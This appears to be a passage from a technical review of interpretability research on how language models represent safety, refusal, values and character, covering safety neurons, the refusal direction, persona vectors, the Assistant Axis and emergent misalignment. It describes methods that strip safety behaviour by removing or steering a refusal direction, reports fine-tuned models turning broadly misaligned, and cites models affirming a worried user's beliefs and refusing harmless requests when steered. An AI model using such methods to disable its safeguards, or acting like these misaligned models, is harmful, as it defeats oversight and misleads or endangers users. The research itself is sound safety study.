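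A high score shows only that safety training changed a neuron's activity. To test whether the change affects replies, Chen and colleagues adapted activation patching to long answers. They ran the safety-trained version on the prompt and copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons into the instruction-tuned version, which then produced the next token. They added this token to the text and repeated the procedure until the reply was complete. A separate model scored how harmful the replies were, with lower scores for safer ones. Because these scores measure harm, a harmless answer can do as well as a refusal.

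Patching about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, had a large effect. The table gives average scores on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety, and the last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Before safety training | With 20,000 neurons patched | After safety training | Share of improvement restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
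| Mistral | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report that patching recovered over 90% of the safety performance. The final scores fit this, since −12.6 is 93% of −13.6. The recovery for Gemma is lower when measured as a share of the improvement due to safety training. Across the three models and four sets of test prompts, that share ranges from 67% to 104%, which is still a large effect for such a small fraction of the neurons.

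Patching random sets of 20,000 neurons, with the same number in each layer as the original set, had no effect. This rules out that any 20,000 neurons would do, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the original neurons were chosen for having changed most in safety training. Random neurons would mostly have changed less, and replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can't have much effect. A harder test would rotate the hidden layers at random, patch the 20,000 rotated coordinates that changed most, and check whether safety improved less than it did with the original neurons.

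The training method also favoured neurons. To keep each neuron's meaning fixed, Chen and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and learned only a multiplier for each activation in the MLP blocks, so safety training could work only by turning individual neurons up or down. The finding that 20,000 neurons were enough is informative, but the experiment could hardly have shown safety training acting along other axes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how ordinary training, which changes all the weights, would affect the result.

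Repeating the training with five random seeds produced sets of neurons that overlapped by over 95%. Since every run started from the same pretrained model, the overlap suggests that safety training uses neurons that already exist.

### Value neurons

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to values in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's four broad groups of values: openness to change, conservation (which includes tradition and security), self-transcendence (concern for others) and self-enhancement (such as the pursuit of power and achievement). With GPT-4o's help, they built ValueInsight, a dataset of 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas and 640 descriptions of people who hold a value or its opposite.

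In one study, a model answered questions in character, sometimes as a person with a given value and sometimes as a person with its opposite. For each neuron, the researchers counted how often its summed activation was positive in each condition and subtracted one rate from the other. If a neuron's sum was positive in 60% of the runs for conservation and 50% for its opposite, the difference δ would be 0.10. Neurons with δ of at least 0.03 counted as favouring the value, and those at −0.03 or below as favouring its opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer qualified, or at most about 57. Most were in the middle layers.

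Researchers often test a neuron by switching it off, but Su and colleagues consider this meaningless for values. Switching off the neurons for French should make a model's French worse, because the opposite of an ability is its absence. But the opposite of valuing tradition is valuing novelty, so a model that no longer favours tradition may just become indifferent, and its replies may look much the same as before. A more informative test is to raise and lower the neurons' activity and see whether the replies shift in opposite directions.

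Su and colleagues multiplied the activations of neurons that favoured a value by 1 + δγ, with γ = 2, and capped the activations of neurons that favoured its opposite at zero. A language model then rated how strongly the replies expressed the value, on a scale from 1 to 5. For openness to change in Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 4.68, compared with 4.42 for the best of three other methods of choosing neurons. Swapping the two groups of neurons lowered the scores, and editing random neurons made little difference.

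The two halves of this edit differ greatly in strength. At δ = 0.03, the multiplier is 1.06, so a neuron linked to the value becomes only 6% more active. In a neuron linked to the opposite, the edit sets any positive activation to zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from switching off the neurons for the opposing value.

The prompts also told the model to adopt the tone of the person described, so some of the neurons may control style. Su and colleagues did not assume that a value direction exists, as researchers do when they start from one and look for neurons near it. But they measured how strongly a reply expresses a value, not what the model chooses when values conflict, so their experiments are better evidence about which neurons are involved in expressing values than about which are involved in holding them.

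### When a set of neurons becomes a population

A supporter of the population doctrine could say that a finding of 20,000 safety neurons favors populations over individual neurons as the unit of analysis. Nobody can examine that many neurons one by one, and Chen and colleagues replaced all of the neurons' activations together.

But the neuron view allows several neurons to share the work. Even Barlow expected several cells to take part in a perception. Other studies have found smaller sets. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts safety neurons at less than 1% of the total. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes a very small set that regulates safety across languages. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that single neurons can gate refusal in seven models.

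These results are hard to compare because each study defined its neurons differently. This also weakens the claim that neurons need no fitting, since the list of safety neurons depends on the researcher's prompts, score and cutoff, even though the neurons themselves are part of the model. A neuron that can gate refusal also doesn't necessarily detect harm.

Chen and colleagues' result supports the claim that a subspace aligned with the neurons' axes can carry most of the effect of this kind of safety training. It does not show that each of the 20,000 neurons is a small safety detector, so the objection succeeds against that reading. The result would still favour neurons over arbitrary directions if rotated axes did worse in the same test.

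### Safety neurons without safety words

To find the tokens that a neuron promotes most, researchers can compare the vector it writes to the residual stream with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token. Chen and colleagues did this for the top safety neurons in Llama 2 and found that the promoted tokens had nothing to do with safety. One neuron promoted words such as "sugar", "mouth" and "flesh", another promoted "and", "with" and "which", and a third promoted closing brackets.

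This is awkward for a view whose main attraction is that one can look at a neuron and see what it does. One could reply that the list covers only a neuron's direct effect on the next token, not its effects on later layers. That reply is less convincing because most of the listed neurons are in the last few of Llama 2's 32 layers, where little processing remains.

A better reply is that the promoted tokens describe only a neuron's output, and what activates the neuron may be easier to understand. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions work on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which short descriptions of neurons predicted when they would be strongly active. It also cites Nick Cammarata's proposal that many neurons with seemingly unrelated meanings each respond to a family of related patterns.

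Both findings give reasons to keep looking, but neither shows what the neurons in Llama 2 were doing. Quite possibly, many of them control the wording and layout of a reply. Safety training changes how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do, and the change score can't separate the two. A neuron for conjunctions might score highly just because cautious replies contain more qualifications. The patching experiment shows that the whole set affects safety, but not how many of its members do. Chen and colleagues say they identified which neurons matter without finding out how those neurons work.

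### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

Chen and colleagues also trained models on preferences for helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked the neurons for each. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, while those for reasoning and information extraction had much less in common with them. About 15,000 neurons ranked near the top for both safety and helpfulness.

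The team then swapped the activations of these shared neurons between models. When a safety-trained Llama 2 received the activations of a helpfulness-trained one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. The reverse swap lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Scores for Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training, occurs because the two goals require different activity from the same neurons.

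If safety and helpfulness depend on the same neurons, we can't tell from a list of those neurons whether a model is being safe or helpful. Defenders of the neuron view can reply that each neuron may have a fixed function that serves both goals. Suppose that one neuron controls how much detail a reply contains and another controls how many warnings it gives. Helpfulness training might lead to an activation of 3 for the detail neuron and 1 for the warning neuron, while safety training might lead to 1 and 3. Both neurons would appear on both lists, and each would do the same thing in both models.

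This reply is consistent with the experiment, which swapped thousands of activations at once and so did not test what any single neuron does. But even in the example, neither neuron is a safety neuron. The two models differ in the balance between warnings and detail, and the natural measure of that balance is the projection of the activations onto (−1, 1)/√2, which is −1.41 for the helpful model and 1.41 for the safe one. The neurons explain how the model produces each kind of reply, but distinguishing safety from helpfulness requires a direction that combines both neurons.

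## The case for a single direction: refusal

A direction summarizes the activity of many neurons in one number, which makes it the simplest unit larger than a neuron. It is also compatible with the finding that safety training can act through about 20,000 neurons. Every MLP neuron writes to the residual stream, so if each of 20,000 neurons adds 0.0005 to the projection onto some direction, together they raise it by 10. Later layers could respond to that total regardless of which neurons contributed to it.

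Neuroscientists use the same unit, which they call the coding dimension, and often find it with the same arithmetic used on language models, the difference in means. For *A midbrain-thalamus-cortex circuit reorganizes cortical dynamics to initiate movement*, researchers recorded from animals waiting to lick left or right. They subtracted each neuron's average firing rate before left licks from its average before right licks, then scaled the list of differences to length one. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* describes the same calculation for two tones that told an animal whether to respond to a touch on its whiskers.

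### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers expect to find directions for concepts because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Early support came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for gender. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

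There is a mathematical reason to expect directions, at least at the end of a network. A language model scores each possible next token by a dot product u · h, where u is a vector for the token and h is the final activation. The logarithm of the odds of token a against token b is therefore

(uₐ − u_b) · h.

Suppose switching a text from English to French always raises the log odds of "roi" against "king" by 5. The switch must then also raise this projection by 5, and the simplest way to do that is to add a fixed vector to h. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of language, that learning next-token probabilities produces such linear structure regardless of the architecture.

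Many refusals begin with the "I" of "I cannot", and the odds of starting with "I" rather than "Sure" are, by construction, a projection onto one direction at the last layer. The proofs don't apply to earlier layers, before the model is choosing words, so they leave open the more interesting question of whether a direction for refusal exists there. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments nevertheless find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and they list this as an open problem.

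In its strong form, the hypothesis is that networks represent all features as directions. The circle of weekdays is a counterexample. The weak form, that networks represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be excluded from the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim should name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. On their definition, a model represents a feature linearly if there are some W and b for which Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error of at most ε. It is a separate claim that the model uses that representation.

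Whether linear probes find a direction can depend on which feature they test for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent were right 99% of the time, while probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62–75% of the time. The model had a direction for whose disc it was, but researchers had first tested for color, and the low accuracy of those probes looked like evidence against a linear representation.

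### Removing and adding the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made refusal the standard example of a direction that models use. They studied 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, spanning five families and 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activation on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college.

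They then tested the direction on 100 new harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model family. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged harmless fell from 97% to 15%.

The second score is needed because phrases are an unreliable sign of refusal. One modified model said it couldn't help and then helped. Another, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round without using a refusal phrase. The problem is worse in newer models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared a phrase list with human labels for a 2025 reasoning model and found that the list caught only 36% of the refusals.

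Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and models began to refuse 100 harmless requests that they normally answered. When Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, it replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. This suggests that the direction controls more than the act of declining. If it controlled only that, the model might have given any other reason or none.

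Removing the direction mostly didn't make the models worse at other tasks, which suggests that it didn't reduce refusals simply by damaging them. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
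|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Some smaller models were exceptions, notably Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. But TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which all 13 models scored lower, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, but with the direction removed it suggested reasons for a cover-up. The direction may therefore affect whether a model contradicts its user as well as whether it declines a request.

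### What "mediated by a single direction" asserts

Arditi and colleagues claim that the direction is necessary for refusal, because the models rarely refused harmful requests without it, and sufficient, because adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both claims concern one behaviour on certain kinds of prompts.

Refusal could have several internal causes even if both claims are true. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the projection onto the direction when a request involves weapons, another adds 2 when a request involves fraud, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 1. Removing the direction would stop both kinds of refusal, even though they have different causes. Something like this seems to happen in the smallest Qwen model, where the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction were spread across four layers.

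A direction that controls refusal may not be the only one that does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that six methods of recovering a refusal direction produced two weakly related families of vectors. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes several refusal directions that all act as a single control when used for steering.

The necessity claim also depends on the context. Developers often put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's request. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 80% of a second set of harmful requests. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it did so for 23%. Evidently, this model could still decline many requests without the direction when explicitly told to be safe. Qwen 7B showed no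 such difference, even with Llama 2's system prompt.

It is less clear what the direction represents. In the data used to find it, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The difference in means may therefore mix harm with refusal, just as it would mix French with food if the French sentences were all about food.

Evidence from base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no chat or safety training, suggests that "refusal" is too narrow a name for the direction. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, but when Arditi and colleagues ran four of them on harmful and harmless instructions, the activations for the harmful ones lay much closer to the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. They infer that safety training repurposed an existing representation. Controlling refusal with the direction does not establish what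 it represents, and they acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a simple name. They call their result an existence proof.

### A vector with many coordinates is still one direction

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, seem at first to contradict this result. They computed steering vectors for refusals of politically sensitive questions, mainly about China, in the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B. In the vector for the layer that tracked refusal best, the ten largest coordinates made up only 1.9% of the total magnitude. From this they concluded that refusal information is spread over many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction".

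A vector with thousands of non-zero coordinates still defines exactly one direction, so the conclusion confuses coordinates with directions. For example, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has two non-zero coordinates but becomes (1, 0) in rotated axes. Arditi and colleagues never claimed that refusal depends on a few coordinates of the residual stream, and they computed their vectors from the averages of every coordinate.

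The model's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates. In a random vector of that length, the ten largest entries would also make up about 1.9% of the sum of absolute values on average, so the steering vector is about as spread out as a random direction. This counts against looking for refusal in single coordinates, but it doesn't show how many directions refusal needs. To show that refusal needs more than one, researchers would have to find refusals that persist after removing the best single direction, or two directions with different kinds of effects.

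The study does contain some evidence of this second sort. García-Ferrero and colleagues steered with a single vector at each layer they changed. Their best version cut the 80B model's refusals of politically sensitive questions from 92% to 24%, while its refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99%. One direction could explain this if political questions produced weaker activity along it, so that a small push took them below the refusal threshold but left harmful requests above it. In that case, a push that reduced political refusals less should not have reduced refusals of harmful requests more. But another version of the vector reduced political refusals only to 34% and cut refusals of harmful requests to 84%.

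The versions also differed in strength and in the number of layers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the two kinds of refusal are partly separate in this model. They were harder to separate in two models with 4 billion parameters, where the same method reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests to 78% in one and 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent all refusals in much the same way.

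### Newer models, other languages and reasoning

The basic finding has held up in mixture-of-experts models, where refusal could have depended on particular experts. Many recent models use this design, in which each layer contains many MLP blocks, or experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that a direction in the residual stream still controlled refusal in all three models they tested, including GPT-OSS 20B, a 2025 model from OpenAI. A direction computed from one expert's output achieved on average about three quarters of the residual-stream direction's effect at its own best location, but only about half at the location where the residual-stream direction worked best. How strongly the router favoured an expert for harmful prompts was also a poor predictor of whether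 that expert gave an effective direction. These results favour the direction over the component as the unit of analysis, because the residual stream adds up contributions from attention, several experts and all earlier layers.

The direction also appears fairly specific to refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Removing the direction made the model less likely to refuse the open-ended questions but left its probability of choosing the correct letter essentially unchanged, so the model does not need the direction to pick the right answer. The paper's main comparison, of how strongly the direction was active in the two formats, gave a clear result in Llama 3.1 8B but only a suggestive one in the newer Qwen3 8B.

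Transfer between languages is more uneven. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested directions from English and three other languages on harmful prompts in different languages. Transfer was close to perfect overall but limited in Yoruba, the only language in the set with very scarce training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In the 2024 model Qwen2.5 14B, directions from languages where safety training had at least partly taken hold worked broadly, while directions from languages where it had largely failed did not work reliably in any language, even others where it had failed. This may reflect the method more than the model. If a model seldom refuses in Bashkir, its average activations on harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts may not differ in refusal, in which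 case subtracting one average from the other cannot reveal a refusal direction.

Reasoning models pose a more serious difficulty because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeated the test on four of them. Removing the direction increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in the older chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30% in relative terms. The 2024 result was persuasive largely because removing the direction changed little besides refusal, so this loss weakens the case that reasoning models have a direction that controls only refusal.

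Yang and colleagues studied the role of the chain of thought in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. When they steered the model away from refusal, it complied with 39% of the requests if they kept its original chain of thought, 70% if it had none, and 94% if it wrote a new one. When they kept the new chain of thought but stopped steering, the model still complied with 48%, so the new chain of thought also had an effect of its own.

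The 94% is similar to what steering achieved in ordinary chat models, so a single direction still gives a great deal of control over this model. The 39% shows that the direction doesn't capture the effect of reasons to refuse that the model has already written. Attention can bring those reasons back into the activations at every later token, and steering along one direction often fails to outweigh them.

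## The case for directions: values and character

Arditi and colleagues needed only two lists of requests to find the refusal direction, because chat models reliably refused one list and answered the other. No list of requests brings out honesty or loyalty so reliably. Researchers have to create the contrast themselves, either by telling a model to act out a trait or by having a judge sort its ordinary replies. Both methods add differences unrelated to the value. A model that acts honestly on request is also following an instruction, and the replies that a judge labels honest may share a tone or topics.

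Arditi and colleagues read activations from the requests, before the model had written anything. Most studies of values instead average activations over the model's replies, so the resulting direction also reflects the words the model has already chosen. Such a direction could represent a value, a style of talking about it, or obedience to a prompt.

### From a description to a direction

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions computed from a written description of a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) explains the method using the trait "evil". The researcher writes one prompt that brings the trait out and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A judge model scores each answer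 from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fail on either. The persona vector is the model's mean activation at a chosen layer for the remaining evil answers, minus the mean for the harmless ones.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to copies of OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not for every trait. The "evil" vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early copies strengthened the same traits in the finished chat model, so later training seems to have kept these directions and changed how strongly the model expresses them.

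The early and late vectors pointed in quite different directions, however. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one, so it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Moving one unit along such an early vector moves the activation about 0.3 units along the final vector and about 0.95 units at right angles to it. Either the small shared part produces most of the effect, or many different directions can strengthen the same trait. In both cases, a vector that strengthens a trait need not be the one that the model itself uses.

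Persona vectors are also least informative about the traits that a model already has, which include the values that developers most want to locate. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. By this definition, 24 traits were natural in Qwen and 29 in gpt-oss, including all nine task-related traits, one of which was "ethical". Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults and not on the defaults themselves. But a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so a small gain doesn't show that the vector has little influence. Subtracting the vector would be a better test, but they only added it in their steering runs.

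A failure to find a vector is hard to interpret too. In gpt-oss, the method could not produce a vector for "evil" because the model refused to write the evil answers. A vector from a fine-tuned copy still affected the original model, so the original had a usable direction that the method missed.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, note that persona vectors can detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. They mapped many characters instead of choosing a few traits, and looked for what distinguished the characters from one another. They used three open models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

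Each model played 275 characters, including an editor, a ghost and a hive. As each character, it answered 240 questions under five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 replies. One question was about how the character viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge removed the replies in which the model had not taken on the role, and the team averaged the activations over the rest. Because they kept full and partial role-play separate, they got between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

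They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. The characters' positions along it were very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary replies lay almost at one end. On a scale with the most extreme characters at 0 and 1, these replies were as little as 0.03 from an end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other components examined.

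The Assistant Axis is the model's mean activation on its ordinary replies minus its mean activation across all the characters it fully played. It was close to the leading component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to identify as the character they were told to play. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

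Some of this structure seems to predate chat training. The components in Gemma's base version were nearly identical to those in the chat version. However, the team ran the base model on replies that the chat model had written, and the same text may produce similar patterns in both, which weakens this evidence. In a more convincing experiment, the team added the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. Chat training may have added the idea of being an AI to an existing idea of a helpful person.

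Lu and colleagues also used the axis to study "persona drift", in which a model slips out of its usual character during a conversation. Another AI model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one case, a user was developing a theory of AI consciousness and their family had become worried. Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality."

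A model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Earlier turns still matter indirectly because they influence what the user writes next. Treating drift as a path through state space requires a different analysis.

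Position on the axis also predicted harmful behaviour to some extent. The team first had Qwen answer a harmless question in character, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant end, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, so it can't identify the values of the character the model has adopted instead.

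It can still be useful for control. Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move from the Assistant end, using the rule

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, taken here to have length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 4, a projection of 6 stays as it is and a projection of 1 rises to 4. Applied at several layers of Qwen and Llama, this rule cut harmful replies to prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues nevertheless doubt that one direction captures the whole Assistant character, and they expect that some of it exists in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

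### Values shown unprompted and values adopted on request

An assistant may defend tradition because it tends to, or because it was instructed to in a system prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same direction underlies both cases. They used the ten values in Schwartz's theory rather than his four broader groups, and collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. They ran most of their experiments on three models, the newest from 2024, and checked their conclusions on others, including two Qwen3 models.

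Each model answered every message twice for each value, once without a system prompt and once with one that told it to prioritise the value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. Han and colleagues then calculated two vectors for each value, an unprompted vector from the replies without a system prompt and a prompted vector from the replies with one. Each vector is the difference in means between replies that expressed the value and replies that didn't.

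To compare the unprompted and prompted vectors, the team found a shared axis and a perpendicular axis along which the vectors differ. For example, if the unprompted vector is (1, 0) and the prompted one is (0.6, 0.8), both have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The shared axis points along their sum, (1.6, 0.8), and the difference axis points along their difference, (0.4, −0.8). Both vectors have a projection of 0.89 onto the shared axis. On the difference axis, the unprompted vector's projection is 0.45 and the prompted vector's is −0.45. The team's "intrinsic-unique" and "prompted-unique" axes are therefore opposite directions along the same line.

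A separate test removed each vector's entire projection onto the other and steered with the remainder. The table shows the average change in value scores for Qwen2.5 7B across ten values and five languages. On the questionnaire, the model rated how well descriptions of people fitted it. In the free-form version, it answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers.

| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (0–10 scale) |
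|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, with overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect without the overlap, while the unprompted vector kept only 27%. Han and colleagues infer that prompting has an additional effect. But in free-form answers, both vectors kept about half of their effect, so this additional effect may matter mainly when the model only has to pick an option.

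Much of this additional influence seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions. For each of the ten values, the team subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one. The resulting differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, but they would have no particular reason to share a direction if prompting only strengthened whichever value the prompt named. Steering along their mean made the models follow instructions more closely in general, including instructions about grammatical gender in translations and system prompts that encouraged unsafe answers. It barely helped with strict formatting tasks, which seemed to be beyond the models' abilities.

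This is unsurprising given how Han and colleagues built the prompted vector. For every prompted reply, the model was told to express the value, so the replies that expressed it were also the ones that followed the instruction. Persona vectors have less of this problem because the model follows an instruction on both sides of the comparison. Some of the problem may remain, though, because a chat model is harmless without being told to be, but has to depart from its training to act evil.

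### From a value direction to neurons

Han and colleagues also traced their directions back to neurons. An MLP block's output is a sum with one term per neuron. Leaving out constant terms, the block adds

Δx = Σ aᵢwᵢ

to the residual stream, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that it writes. For any direction u of length one, the block changes the projection by

u · Δx = Σ aᵢ(u · wᵢ).

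Each neuron's contribution to a value direction is its activation multiplied by the projection of its output vector onto that direction. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and its output vector has projections of 0.3 onto the shared axis and 0.1 onto the difference axis, it adds 0.6 along the shared axis and 0.2 along the difference axis.

The team kept the neurons whose output vectors had the largest components in the plane of the two value vectors. They classified a neuron as "shared" if its component lay within 30° of the shared axis. The neuron in the example qualifies, at about 18°. Ranking neurons by component size ignores activations, so a rarely active neuron can still rank highly. The team therefore also increased the neurons' activity and found that both shared and non-shared neurons could make replies express a value more strongly, and that shared neurons often had the larger effect.

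Automated descriptions suggested that neurons on the prompted and unprompted sides responded to different things. For achievement, neurons on the unprompted side responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks. For security, neurons on the prompted side more often responded to obvious words such as "warning" and "threat". This method can find only neurons that write along directions the team had already chosen, whereas the ValueInsight study looked for neurons without assuming a direction.

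### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original case from 2025, a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model may be treating the examples as evidence about what kind of character it is supposed to be. If so, it would need to have had some representation of that character before fine-tuning.

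In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for this representation in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. The model processed the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described them as cautious. Because the reply was identical, differences in its activations had to come from the described speaker. Nadaf found the four main directions of difference in each of four domains, including code. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

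Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector produced none. These results are good evidence that the subspace has a causal role.

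It is less clear what that role is. Removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. The model had also already had chat training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the subspace came from pretraining.

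Other evidence suggests that misalignment involves more than one direction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare harmful and harmless fine-tuned versions of four models. Harmful training amplified latents related to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and suppressed latents related to refusal and to being an assistant. About 20% of the latents they selected for testing induced misalignment when used for steering, but the effects differed. In Gemma 2, for example, one latent produced megalomania and another produced rigid views on gender. How much fine-tuning changed a latent's activity did not predict how well it worked for steering, so a large change is a poor guide to what causes the behaviour.

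*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also describes a partly shared subspace rather than one universal axis. In its experiments, LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, moved the model towards the misaligned persona, while training all the weights moved it away. All three of Nadaf's main examples of misaligned models were trained with LoRA, so Nadaf's finding may not carry over to other training methods.

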